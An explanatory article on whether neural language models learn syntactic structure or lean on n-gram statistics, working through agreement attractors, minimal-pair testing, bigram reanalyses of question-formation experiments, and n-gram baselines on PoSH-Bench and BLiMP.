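# Whether neural language models rely on n-gram statistics instead of syntax, and how to tell

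## N-gram statistics, syntactic structure, and why they are hard to tell apart

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to do this from enormous amounts of writing, and the sentences they produce are nearly always grammatical. This may be because they have learned syntactic structure, meaning how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, which rules such as subject-verb agreement depend on. Or they may have learned which words tend to follow which others, and produce the grammatical word because it is usually also the common one. A network could also do some of both.

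The meaning of a high score on a grammar test depends on which explanation is correct, and so do the errors we should expect. A network that relies on common word sequences should make mistakes in sentences where the common sequence is the ungrammatical one.

### N-gram models

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a bigram has two and a trigram has three. In practice the units are often tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits a text. An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous n−1 words. The mathematician Andrei Markov applied this idea to letters in 1913, when he sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) calculate from his counts that 43% of the letters were vowels. The figure was 66% after a consonant and only 13% after a vowel, so knowing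 one letter's type helps a good deal in predicting the next letter's type.

With words the method is the same. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the standard formula, in which C stands for the number of times a string occurs in the corpus, the body of text that supplies the counts:

P(w | previous n−1 words) = C(previous n−1 words, then w) / C(previous n−1 words)

Their example corpus contains 9,332 queries to a restaurant guide. The word "want" occurs 927 times, and "to" follows it 608 times, so a bigram model gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want". An n-gram model calculates the probability of a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the n−1 words before it.

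Any corpus lacks many valid word sequences, and the bare formula gives all of them a probability of zero. Smoothing takes a little probability from the sequences that did occur and spreads it over those that did not. The crudest method adds one to every count, but this distorts the probabilities too much for real use. In the restaurant corpus, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. Back-off uses a shorter context when a sequence never occurred, going from the trigram to the bigram and, if necessary, to the frequency of the single word. Interpolation instead always mixes estimates from the long and short contexts, in proportions that the builder tunes on separate text.

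Neural networks replaced n-gram models because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, n-gram models have two problems that more text does not fix. The number of probabilities to estimate grows exponentially with n, and what a model learns about one word does not carry over to other words. A neural network represents words that occur in similar contexts in similar ways, and it can use far more than a few preceding words. It therefore does not have to behave like an n-gram model, but whether it still does, at least part of the time, depends on what it learned.

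### Agreement and the nearest word

The standard test case is subject-verb agreement. English speakers say "the key is" but "the keys are" because the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject, wherever that noun stands. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "to the cabinet" is part of the phrase headed by "keys", so "cabinet" does not affect the verb's form. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject's main noun and the verb and differs from that main noun in number.

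Some invented counts show what a bigram model does with this.

| Word | Occurrences | Followed by "are" | Followed by "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 200 | 30 | 2 |
| cabinet | 100 | 1 | 20 |

After "The keys", the model gives "are" a probability of 30/200, or 0.15, and "is" a probability of 2/200, or 0.01. It favours the right form by fifteen to one. After "The keys to the cabinet", the only word that counts is "cabinet". Now "is" has a probability of 0.20 and "are" of 0.01, and the model favours the wrong form by twenty to one. (The stray counts are realistic. "One of the keys is missing" adds to "keys is", and "the doors of the cabinet are open" adds to "cabinet are".)

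Researchers usually report such results as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the example, "are" has a surprisal of 2.7 bits after "The keys" and 6.6 bits after "The keys to the cabinet", where the ungrammatical "is" has only 2.3. The versions of the sentence with "are" and "is" form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one respect and only one is grammatical. A model passes the item if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability. When the comparison covers whole sentences, the words after the verb count too, so a bigram model's result also depends a little on whether "are on" or "is on" is more frequent.

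### Why no fixed window is long enough

A longer window solves the problem for this sentence. "Keys" is four words before the verb, so the window of a model with n = 5 includes it. But English speakers can keep adding modifiers, as in "the keys to the cabinet in the hall" or "the keys to the cabinet in the hall of the house". Each of these modifying phrases has three words, so after k of them the subject is 3k + 1 words before the verb, and it falls outside the window once 3k + 1 is greater than n − 1. This takes two phrases for n = 5 and seven for n = 20.

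Once the subject falls outside the last n−1 words, an n-gram model can't reliably predict the verb's number, however much text it is trained on. Suppose one sentence begins with "The keys" and another with "The key", and the same long string of modifiers follows both. If that string is at least n−1 words long, the model must give "are" the same probability in both sentences, and the same holds for "is". The first sentence needs "are" and the second needs "is", so the model gets one of them wrong whichever form it gives the higher probability. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, conclude more generally that no n-gram model with a fixed n can capture agreement.

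In practice the problem starts much earlier, because there are too many possible long contexts to count. Miller and Chomsky give an ordinary sentence that begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and whose verb, "are", is the seventeenth word. A model needs fifteen words of context to link "people" to "are". Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000 to the power of 15, or 10⁴⁵, possible contexts of that length. A more recent project called infini-gram can look up n-grams of any length in a corpus of five trillion tokens, so n no longer has to be fixed. But a long context is useful only if the corpus contains that exact string. Otherwise the model has to fall back on a shorter context, which leaves out the subject.

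### Why the two accounts usually agree

Sentences like these are uncommon, so most agreement questions reveal little about what a neural network is doing. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and found that the subject usually stood directly before the verb or one word away from it. They then trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state as it goes, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. One version of the network received only the common nouns before the verb, in order. It was wrong 4.2% of the time, compared with 32% for always answering "singular", so the sequence of nouns is enough for most agreement decisions in Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the same network was wrong 46.4% of the time, and the rule "agree with the nearest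 noun" is by definition wrong every time.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 sentences, the noun nearest the verb has the same grammatical number as the subject. A model that follows syntactic structure gets verb agreement right in all 100, while one that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets it right in 90, so the two give different answers on only 10 sentences.

Now suppose a neural network scores 95. It might follow the structure everywhere and make random slips in 5% of cases. Or it might use the nearest noun in half of all sentences and the structure in the other half, which also comes to 95, because the nearest noun gives the right answer in the 90 easy sentences. On the 10 hard sentences, however, the network with random slips should get nine or ten right, and the mixed one about five. Linzen and colleagues recommend choosing test sentences for their grammatical difficulty, since flawed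 heuristics can score very well on a random sample.

The same proportions hold during training. If the nearest-noun rule fails on only 10 verbs in 100, a network can remove most of its agreement error without learning anything about phrases. The errors on those 10 verbs continue until it learns more, so they still provide some training signal beyond the rule.

### Linear rules and word classes

Not every alternative to syntax is an n-gram. "Agree with the first noun" is a linear rule, meaning that it refers only to word order and needs no phrases. Yet it works at any distance, and it gets "The keys to the cabinet are" right however many modifiers follow the noun. "Agree with the nearest noun" is also a linear rule, and it often makes the same prediction as a bigram, but the two differ in "The keys upstairs are". The word before the verb, "upstairs", has no grammatical number, while the nearest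 noun, "keys", is plural, so the rule correctly selects "are".

| Rule | The keys **are** | The keys to the cabinet **are** | The keys upstairs **are** | Near the cabinets the key **is** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | right | wrong | no information | right |
| Agree with the nearest noun | right | wrong | right | right |
| Agree with the first noun | right | right | right | wrong |
| Agree with the subject | right | right | right | right |

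A network that handles the cabinet sentence correctly has therefore done something a bigram model cannot, but it may just be making the verb agree with the first noun. Ruling that out requires a sentence like the one in the last column, where the first noun is not the subject.

N-grams over classes of words also make n-gram statistics hard to distinguish from syntax. Their importance goes back to 1957, when the linguist Noam Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is ungrammatical. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would have to treat the two as equally remote from the language.

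Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, showed that this does not follow. It assumes that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever it has not met, and smoothing methods had already removed that assumption by 1953. Pereira built a bigram model that goes from one word to the next by way of a hidden class:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ over classes c of P(next word | c) × P(c | previous word)

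Pereira's model used 16 word classes. An algorithm learned them without being given any word groupings, by adjusting the class probabilities step by step to fit a body of newspaper text. Suppose one class holds mostly plural nouns. The model can then give "ideas" a reasonable probability after "green", even if "green ideas" never appears in the training text, because "green" often precedes other words of that class. The classes also make the model smaller. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all bigrams has 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000. The model made the grammatical sentence roughly 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

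This is still a bigram model, with no phrases and access to only the previous word. After "The keys to the cabinet" it would choose the next class from "cabinet" alone and fail as the word-based model does. So a model's success on a sentence that nobody has written before is evidence that it generalises beyond the word sequences in its training data, but not that it uses nested structure. Longer windows over classes help, but only up to a point. Miller and Chomsky assumed that about four categories could follow at each position, which reduces their 10⁴⁵ contexts to 4¹⁵, or about a billion. They thought this was still far too many to learn in a childhood of about 10⁸ seconds.

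*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) gives Chomsky's claim a more charitable reading. On this reading, Chomsky had in mind a learner that had only the sentences it had met, and his point was that probabilities cannot yield grammatical contrasts without some theory of induction, that is, of how to generalise from those sentences to new ones. Pereira's 16 classes are a small theory of that kind. How much of grammar such theories can cover is a separate question. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse and colleagues (2018) tested a trigram model and a recurrent neural network on Chomsky's sentence and on examples from linguistics journals and a textbook, and they concluded that the models did not capture some syntactic phenomena.

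### Why tests use pairs of sentences

The green-ideas comparison works because both sentences contain the same words. Without that control, probability is a poor guide to grammar, because a grammatical sentence about something unusual can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence about something common.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this observation into a small theory. They suppose that a writer has a message m in mind and puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with some error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over everything that could have led to it:

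P(s) = Σ over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that each message has one correct wording and that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε. For a grammatical sentence, the sum then reduces to roughly (1 − ε) × P(m), which is nearly P(m), so the sentence's probability depends mostly on how likely anyone is to want to say it. The probability of an ungrammatical string one error away is the same P(m) multiplied by a penalty of about ε/K, where K is the number of different errors the writer could have made at that step.

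Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable. If a common message has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a rare one 10⁻¹⁰, the faulty version of the common message has a probability of 10⁻⁹, ten times that of the correct version of the rare one. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, for example, assigns higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. In a well-made pair, both sentences carry the same message, so P(m) cancels and only the penalty for the error remains.

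A poorly constructed pair of sentences can give a misleading result. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but sentences about a man are so much more common than sentences about someone named Cordelia that a model could favour the second even if it had learned the rule for reflexive pronouns.

They tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2, the much larger Llama-3-70B and two Chinese models. As the theory predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated. Differences in log-probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. In English, this second correlation weakened as the sentences in a pair differed more in meaning, but that effect did not clearly replicate in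 Chinese.

The models chose the grammatical sentence in a pair about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences instead, the best score ranked a randomly drawn grammatical sentence above a randomly drawn ungrammatical one 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best pooled results came from scores that correct for sentence length, and raw probability did worse.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues had counted this kind of overlap against the models. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another, and that if probability tells us anything about grammar, some threshold should divide good sentences from bad. No language model could meet the demand for a threshold. Probabilities sum to one and there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, so any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is more probable than infinitely many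 grammatical sentences. Leivada and colleagues' point about human judgment is harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues answer it mainly by arguing that a fair test has to suit what it measures, and that language models learn to predict text, which doesn't require judging single sentences.

Pairs such as "The keys are" and "The keys is" hold the message constant but not bigram frequency. In the invented corpus, "keys are" occurs 30 times and "keys is" occurs twice. A model that picks the right one is sensitive to the contrast, but the pair alone is not enough to tell whether that sensitivity comes from phrase structure or bigram counts.

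### Sufficiency, resemblance and reliance

Researchers have brought n-gram models to bear on this problem in several ways, and the results support different claims.

N-gram statistics are sufficient for a test if they are enough to pass it. Researchers check this by running an n-gram model as a baseline, which shows what score is possible without syntax. Sufficiency is a property of the test, so it does not show how a neural network passes. If a bigram model scores 90%, a neural network's 90% is not evidence of syntax. It does not show that the network uses bigrams either, because a model with a perfect grammar would also pass. If the baseline fails and the network passes, that still does not prove the network has syntax, because it may be using a longer linear rule.

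Resemblance means that a neural network's predictions are close to those of an n-gram model. It describes the network's output, typically over a large sample of ordinary text, and even a network that uses syntax will show some of it. In the example of the 100 verbs, a model that followed structure perfectly would match the nearest-noun rule 90 times. A resemblance of 90% therefore would not show how the network handles agreement. For that, we would need to look at its predictions in the other 10 sentences, where the rule and the structure give different answers.

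The claim that a network relies on a local statistic is causal. It means that the network's output would change if the statistic changed and the structure stayed fixed. The simplest test is to replace "The keys to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinets". The structure and the correct verb stay the same, but the noun next to the verb is now one that "are" commonly follows. If the network's probability for "are" rises relative to "is", the singular "cabinet" had been lowering it. Reliance can also be partial. A network may give "are" the higher probability in both versions, but by a wide margin after "cabinets" and a narrow one after "cabinet". A test that records only right and wrong answers will miss this difference.

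Even then, the neighbouring noun could affect the verb for reasons other than n-gram statistics. People also sometimes make the verb agree with an attractor, as Linzen and colleagues point out, and few linguists would conclude from this that people lack syntax. A network might likewise identify the phrases but occasionally take the wrong noun as the subject. One way to separate the possibilities is to keep the attractor singular and vary only how often "is" follows it. Suppose "is" follows "cabinet" in 20 of every 100 occurrences and "drawer" in only 2, with "are" equally rare after both. A network that relies on bigrams should give "is" a much higher probability after "The keys to the cabinet" than after "The keys to the drawer". If the network merely confuses a singular noun with the subject, the two nouns should mislead it about equally.

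## Question formation: a bigram model that seemed to learn a structural rule

English speakers form a yes/no question by putting an auxiliary verb, such as "is", "can" or "did", at the front of the sentence. "The man is ordering dinner" becomes "Is the man ordering dinner?" When a statement has two auxiliaries, as in "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner", speakers move the one in the main clause, which gives "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" Moving the first auxiliary instead produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?"

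"Move the first auxiliary" is a linear rule, and like "agree with the nearest noun" it usually works, because most statements that people turn into questions have only one auxiliary. To find out that the rule is wrong, a learner needs to hear a question whose subject contains its own auxiliary, and children rarely do. Fitz and Chang (2017) cite a count by Brian MacWhinney, who found one example in about 3 million utterances from CHILDES, a database of conversations with young children. Yet *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which children reliably favoured the main-clause rule and only occasionally made the errors that the linear rule would produce.

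Chomsky made this the standard example of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. What children hear is compatible with several rules and contains too little to eliminate the wrong ones, yet children settle on the right one. The argument's conclusion is that they must be born with some bias towards rules that depend on structure.

Critics have mostly attacked the premise that the input contains too little evidence. Pullum and Scholz (2002) found at least five of the supposedly missing questions among the first 500 questions in a *Wall Street Journal* corpus, though newspaper text differs from the speech toddlers learn from. Others reply that children don't need to hear such questions, because other sentences provide indirect evidence about which form is right. If even a bigram model could pick the right question without training on any like it, the input would contain more evidence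 than the argument assumes.

### Reali and Christiansen's experiment

Reali and Christiansen (2003) tried this in *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*. They trained a bigram and a trigram model on 10,082 sentences, about 34,000 words, spoken by nine mothers to children between 13 and 21 months old. None of the sentences was a question of the relevant kind. They then tested both models on 100 new pairs of sentences, such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?"

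Because the corpus was so small, they smoothed the counts by interpolation. In the bigram model, half of a word's probability came from the word before it and half from its overall frequency:

P(w | previous word) = ½ × C(previous word, w) / C(previous word) + ½ × C(w) / (total words)

The bigram model gave the grammatical question the higher probability in 95 of the 100 pairs, and the trigram model did so in 92. The margins were small. The bigram model's surprisal averaged 0.83 bits lower for the grammatical question, a difference of less than a factor of two in probability.

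Reali and Christiansen published a fuller version in 2005, *Uncovering the richness of the stimulus*, using a corpus of 10,705 utterances. *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues, 2008) reports that the bigram model was right on 96% of the pairs in that study. Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough statistical information to tell the two kinds of question apart.

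A bigram model cannot represent a main clause, so Kam and colleagues wanted to know what this one was relying on instead. They recreated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and 100 test pairs of their own, and the model got 87 right.

### One pair, bigram by bigram

One of their pairs is "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Both questions share their first four bigrams, from "is the" to "boy who", so only the last three can affect the choice. The table lines these up by their second word.

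| Grammatical question | Probability | Ungrammatical question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| who is | 0.13484 | crying is | 0.00718 |
| is crying | 0.00004 | who crying | 0.00004 |
| crying hurt | 0.00003 | is hurt | 0.00003 |

(Kam and colleagues label these figures as multiplied by 100,000, but their counts and their other tables fit only a factor of 1,000, so the probabilities here use that.)

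Of these six bigrams, only "who is" occurs in the corpus. For the other five, the first half of the formula is zero, and the rest depends only on the second word's frequency. So "is crying" and "who crying" get the same probability, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt", and these pairs cancel when the two questions are compared. The result depends only on "who is", with a probability of 0.13484, and "crying is", with 0.00718. The model therefore makes the grammatical question about 19 times more probable.

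The template required every grammatical question in the test to contain either "who is" or "that is". The ungrammatical version never had either bigram in the same place. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the model's 87 correct answers to these bigrams.

They then checked where these bigrams occurred in the training corpus. It had 12 instances of "who is", all from questions such as "Who is in there?", and 23 of "that is", all from sentences such as "That is a rose". None was in a relative clause. The model did well because English happens to use the same words for relative pronouns as for asking questions and pointing at things.

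### Other test sentences

If that coincidence explains the score, removing it should lower the score. Kam and colleagues relabelled the relative pronouns as "who-rel" and "that-rel" in both the corpus and the test questions, so that the model counted them separately from other uses of "who" and "that". They also replaced the relative pronouns with "the", since many languages, including German, use the same forms for relative pronouns and articles. Other experiments kept ordinary English but changed the type of question, and the last used Dutch.

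| Test questions | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative pronouns relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that front a main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

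The wagon question shows where the ties come from. Its ungrammatical partner is "Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?" None of the six bigrams that distinguish the two questions, such as "sister is" and "pushing red", occurs in the corpus, so both get exactly the same score. Some of the failure is therefore due to the size of the corpus. But Kam had found in earlier work that larger corpora, which included speech to older children, improved results on these English question types only modestly. When the model did decide between questions of this type, it was right on 35 of 50, which is better than chance.

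Kam and colleagues consider whether the original success can be defended on the grounds that children may also carry what they know about "who" in questions over to "who" in relative clauses, and that the overlap helps them. They point out that such children should make other mistakes. A child who treats the two kinds of "that" as one word might also use "this" as a relative pronoun and accept "Hug the boy this is crying". Kam and colleagues know of no reports that children do this, nor of evidence that languages without the overlap are harder to learn.

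Bigram statistics were therefore enough to pass Reali and Christiansen's test, but not to form questions. English speakers who put the right auxiliary first in "Is the lady who is there eating?" can also do so in the wagon and drum examples. Kam and colleagues do not claim to have proved that children need innate grammar. They leave open whether stronger statistical learners would do better, and they advise anyone who reports success with one to work out which part of the input produced it.

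### Neural networks on the same problem

Bigram models are weak learners, so we can't conclude much about neural networks from their failure. Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words of CHILDES, excluding the children's own speech. A transformer is the type of network behind current large language models, and it can draw directly on any earlier word in its context. Both types of network predicted ordinary child-directed speech better than a 5-gram model trained on the same text. Their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits per word, was about 20, compared with 24 for the 5-gram model. They also did well on many of the minimal pairs in Zorro, a grammar test that uses a child's vocabulary.

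Yedetore and colleagues used a stricter test for questions than comparing two sentences. From "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they built six candidates by copying either auxiliary to the front and then deleting the first, the second or neither from its original place. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network chose it second-least often, and most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?"

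That mistake is informative because it differs from the correct question only in its first word and contains no odd sequence such as "who seen" or "boy did". It is ungrammatical because "has" at the beginning does not go with "try" at the end, eight words later. A 5-gram window is too short to contain both words. The networks had access to both, but in most cases they still chose the wrong first word. A model that relied only on how well nearby words fit together could easily make the same choice, but the errors do not prove that the networks were using n-grams.

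Results also vary with the network's architecture. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), McCoy, Frank and Linzen compared six architectures of recurrent network, the family that includes LSTMs. Only one consistently generalised by the structural rule.

### PoSH-Bench

A recent benchmark puts question formation alongside other cases that linguists have used in the same argument. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, introduced PoSH-Bench, which has nine subcategories of 500 minimal pairs each, covering four phenomena:

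- Question formation: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, the rules for words such as "herself": "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself".
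- *Wanna*, which cannot replace "want to" in every position: "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

Estimates of how much language a child has heard by age five range from about 6 to 60 million words, so Yang and colleagues built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters transcribed speech, and added one of 100 million words for comparison. They also made Wikipedia sets of the same sizes. They trained transformers with GPT-2's design, LSTMs and a smoothed 5-gram model on each set. They counted a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity.

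For the three smaller child-oriented sets, they made a filtered version without direct evidence. They removed every question with a relative clause on its subject (about 0.22% of the sentences) and every sentence in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a reflexive such as "herself" (about 0.07%). To check the filter, they read 1,000 of the remaining questions with at least two auxiliaries and found none that would contradict the linear rule. A second version, with the same number of sentences, kept the direct evidence at its natural rate.

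The table gives the percentage of correct pairs. The 10- and 50-million-word sets are filtered, and the 100-million-word set is unfiltered.

| | 5-gram, 10M | Transformer, 10M | 5-gram, 50M | Transformer, 50M | 5-gram, 100M | Transformer, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 60.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 65.1 | 43.4 | 73.1 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 61.4 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 81.5 |
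| *Wanna* | 77.4 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 92.1 |

On question formation, the 5-gram model beats the transformer in all three columns. Yang and colleagues correctly stress that the transformers are significantly above chance on the filtered data even at 10 million words, but a score of 55.7% is weak evidence of a structural rule when a model that uses only short word sequences scores 60.7%. The 5-gram model is not good at question formation either, and in the unfiltered sets of 10 to 50 million words it scores only 50% to 53%, slightly behind the transformer.

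Models with similar averages can also behave differently, as the transformer and the 5-gram model evidently do at 100 million words. When the relative clause is of the type "who the boy did see", the 5-gram model scores 62% and the transformer 48%. When it is of the type "who did read the book", the 5-gram model scores 47% and the transformer 58%.

A model can score well on the *wanna* pairs without having learned anything about *wanna*. The two questions in a pair differ only in their first word, and "when do" is a more common opening than "who do". This may partly explain why the 5-gram model passes about three-quarters of the filtered pairs. On the 50-million-word set, its score drops from 74.6% to 5.8% when the training data again includes the tiny share of direct evidence, although its perplexity on ordinary text hardly changes. Differences of a few points between an n-gram baseline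 and a network mean little if the baseline can move that far.

### What the binding scores leave open

On binding, the transformer clearly does something that the 5-gram model does not. The 5-gram model stays below 50% with every corpus and at every size, while the transformer reaches 73% and the LSTM 76%. In "The boy said that the girl likes herself", the word that decides the reflexive, "girl", is inside the 5-gram window. But the exact sequence "that the girl likes herself" is rare in this amount of text, so the model usually backs off to a shorter one, such as "likes herself" or "likes himself", which leaves out "girl".

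Even so, the transformer may not have learned the structural rule. Its 73% is the average of 91% on one subcategory and 55% on the other. The first includes sentences like the one about the girl, in which the linear rule "match the nearest noun" gives the right reflexive. The second uses four sentence templates. The nearest-noun rule also works for two of them, as in "The boy said that Tom's sister likes herself", but fails for the other two, as in "The girl said that the man who helped the woman likes himself", where the nearest noun is "woman". If each template supplies the same number of pairs, the rule scores 50% on this subcategory, close to the transformer's 55%. Separate scores for the four templates would show whether the transformer follows the nearest-noun rule.

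### Large models and small amounts of data

To check that the benchmark was sound, Yang and colleagues also gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored above 90% on all nine subcategories. It got at least 96.8% on each type of question formation and 99.4% on the harder binding pairs. Neither the nearest-noun rule nor a 5-gram model of the kind they trained can produce that score on the harder binding pairs.

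GPT-5.4's score is not quite comparable with those of the small models, which were tested on the probabilities they assigned to sentences. GPT-5.4 was given both sentences in a prompt and had to answer A or B, so it could draw on any text about grammar in its training data, presumably including linguists' discussions of these constructions. The original GPT-2 is easier to compare because it has the same design as the larger of the small transformers and was tested the same way. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on question formation, while that small transformer, trained on 100 million words, scored 52%.

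More text evidently helps, but the poverty of the stimulus argument concerns learners who have little of it. A network trained on vastly more text than any child hears can show that the rule is learnable from text without a built-in grammar, but not that the amount a child hears would be enough. Nobody has filtered the relevant questions out of GPT-5.4's training data either, so we can't tell from its score whether it relied on indirect evidence or on direct exposure to thousands of such questions.

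Children do much better on their smaller share. In studies that Yang and colleagues collect, children's accuracy on question formation rose from 38% before about age four and a half to 80% by age six, and their accuracy on binding reached 89% at about six. These scores came from tasks such as producing questions or acting out sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the models' scores. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) add in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* that researchers usually train a network on the same text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. After comparing nine such studies and competitions, they conclude that language models have neither refuted nor proved the argument. A network that learned the main-clause rule from 50 million words would be strong evidence against the argument, but the best question-formation score among PoSH-Bench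 networks trained on 50 million words or fewer was 61%, from a transformer trained on Wikipedia.

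## Scoring n-gram models and simple word-order rules on grammar benchmarks

Kam and colleagues closely examined a bigram model that passed a test of question formation and found out what the test measured. Researchers can check any grammar test the same way by running it on a model that cannot represent syntax. They then discount the parts that model passes, since a neural network could also pass them without syntax.

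Discounting a group of pairs means leaving it out, not subtracting the baseline's score from the network's. If the baseline scores 70% and the network 90%, the network could have used syntax for all the pairs, or a linear rule for all of them, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure how often it used syntax.

### BLiMP and its 5-gram baseline

BLiMP is one of the most widely used collections of minimal pairs, according to Bazin and colleagues. To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2020) wrote templates for 67 narrow grammatical contrasts, which fall into 12 broader groups. A program then filled the templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 to make 1,000 pairs for each contrast. To check the pairs, 20 people judged five from each contrast. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. Individual judges agreed 88.6% of the time, which is the human score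 that models have to match.

The 5-gram baseline was trained on 3.1 billion tokens. Warstadt and colleagues compared it with an LSTM and Transformer-XL, each trained on roughly 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and with a large version of GPT-2, which they estimate was trained on about 8 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of pairs scored correctly for most of these models. In each example, the grammatical choice comes first.

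| Group and example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms: "Aaron broke/broken the unicycle" | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Argument structure: "Rose wasn't disturbing/boasting Mark" | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Determiner-noun agreement: "that chair/chairs" | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Control and raising: "There was bound/unable to be a fish escaping" | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
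| Binding: "Carlos said that Lori helped him/himself" | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Subject-verb agreement: "These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla" | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap: "Brett knew what/that many waiters find" | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Islands: "Whose hat should Tonya wear?"/"Whose should Tonya wear hat?" | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers: "No boy knew fewer than/at most six guys" | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
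| Reflexive agreement: "Many girls insulted themselves/herself" | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Negative polarity: "The truck has clearly/ever tipped over" | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Ellipsis: "one big museum and Eva passed several"/"one museum and Eva passed several big" | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| **All pairs** | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the 5-gram model's low average score, 61.2%, that local word statistics alone probably cannot solve BLiMP. That is right for the benchmark as a whole, but the model's results vary widely across the 67 sets. It scores 80% or more on 20 of them and below 25% on seven. It also beats the LSTM on control and raising and on islands, although its lead on islands comes mostly from one set, where it scores 96% and the LSTM scores 32%.

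Within the two agreement groups, the 5-gram model's score depends on whether the agreeing words are adjacent. These are averages over the relevant sets:

| | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner next to noun | 87 | 88 | 86 | 95 | 92 |
| Adjective between them | 53 | 83 | 81 | 92 | 93 |
| Subject next to verb | 80 | 86 | 80 | 96 | 95 |
| Distracting noun between them | 23 | 70 | 69 | 76 | 84 |

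An n-gram model can choose "Carl cures those horses" over "Carl cures that horses" by comparing the bigrams "those horses" and "that horses". In "Some actors buy these gray books", an adjective separates the determiner from the noun. The sequence "these gray books" may never occur in the corpus, in which case the model backs off to "gray books", which is the same whether the determiner is right or wrong. The model's score on such pairs therefore falls to about chance.

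A distracting noun pushes the 5-gram model's score well below chance. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", "lights" is an attractor, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", and the model gets only 24% of such pairs right. Random guessing would get half of them right, so the model must systematically score the wrong form higher.

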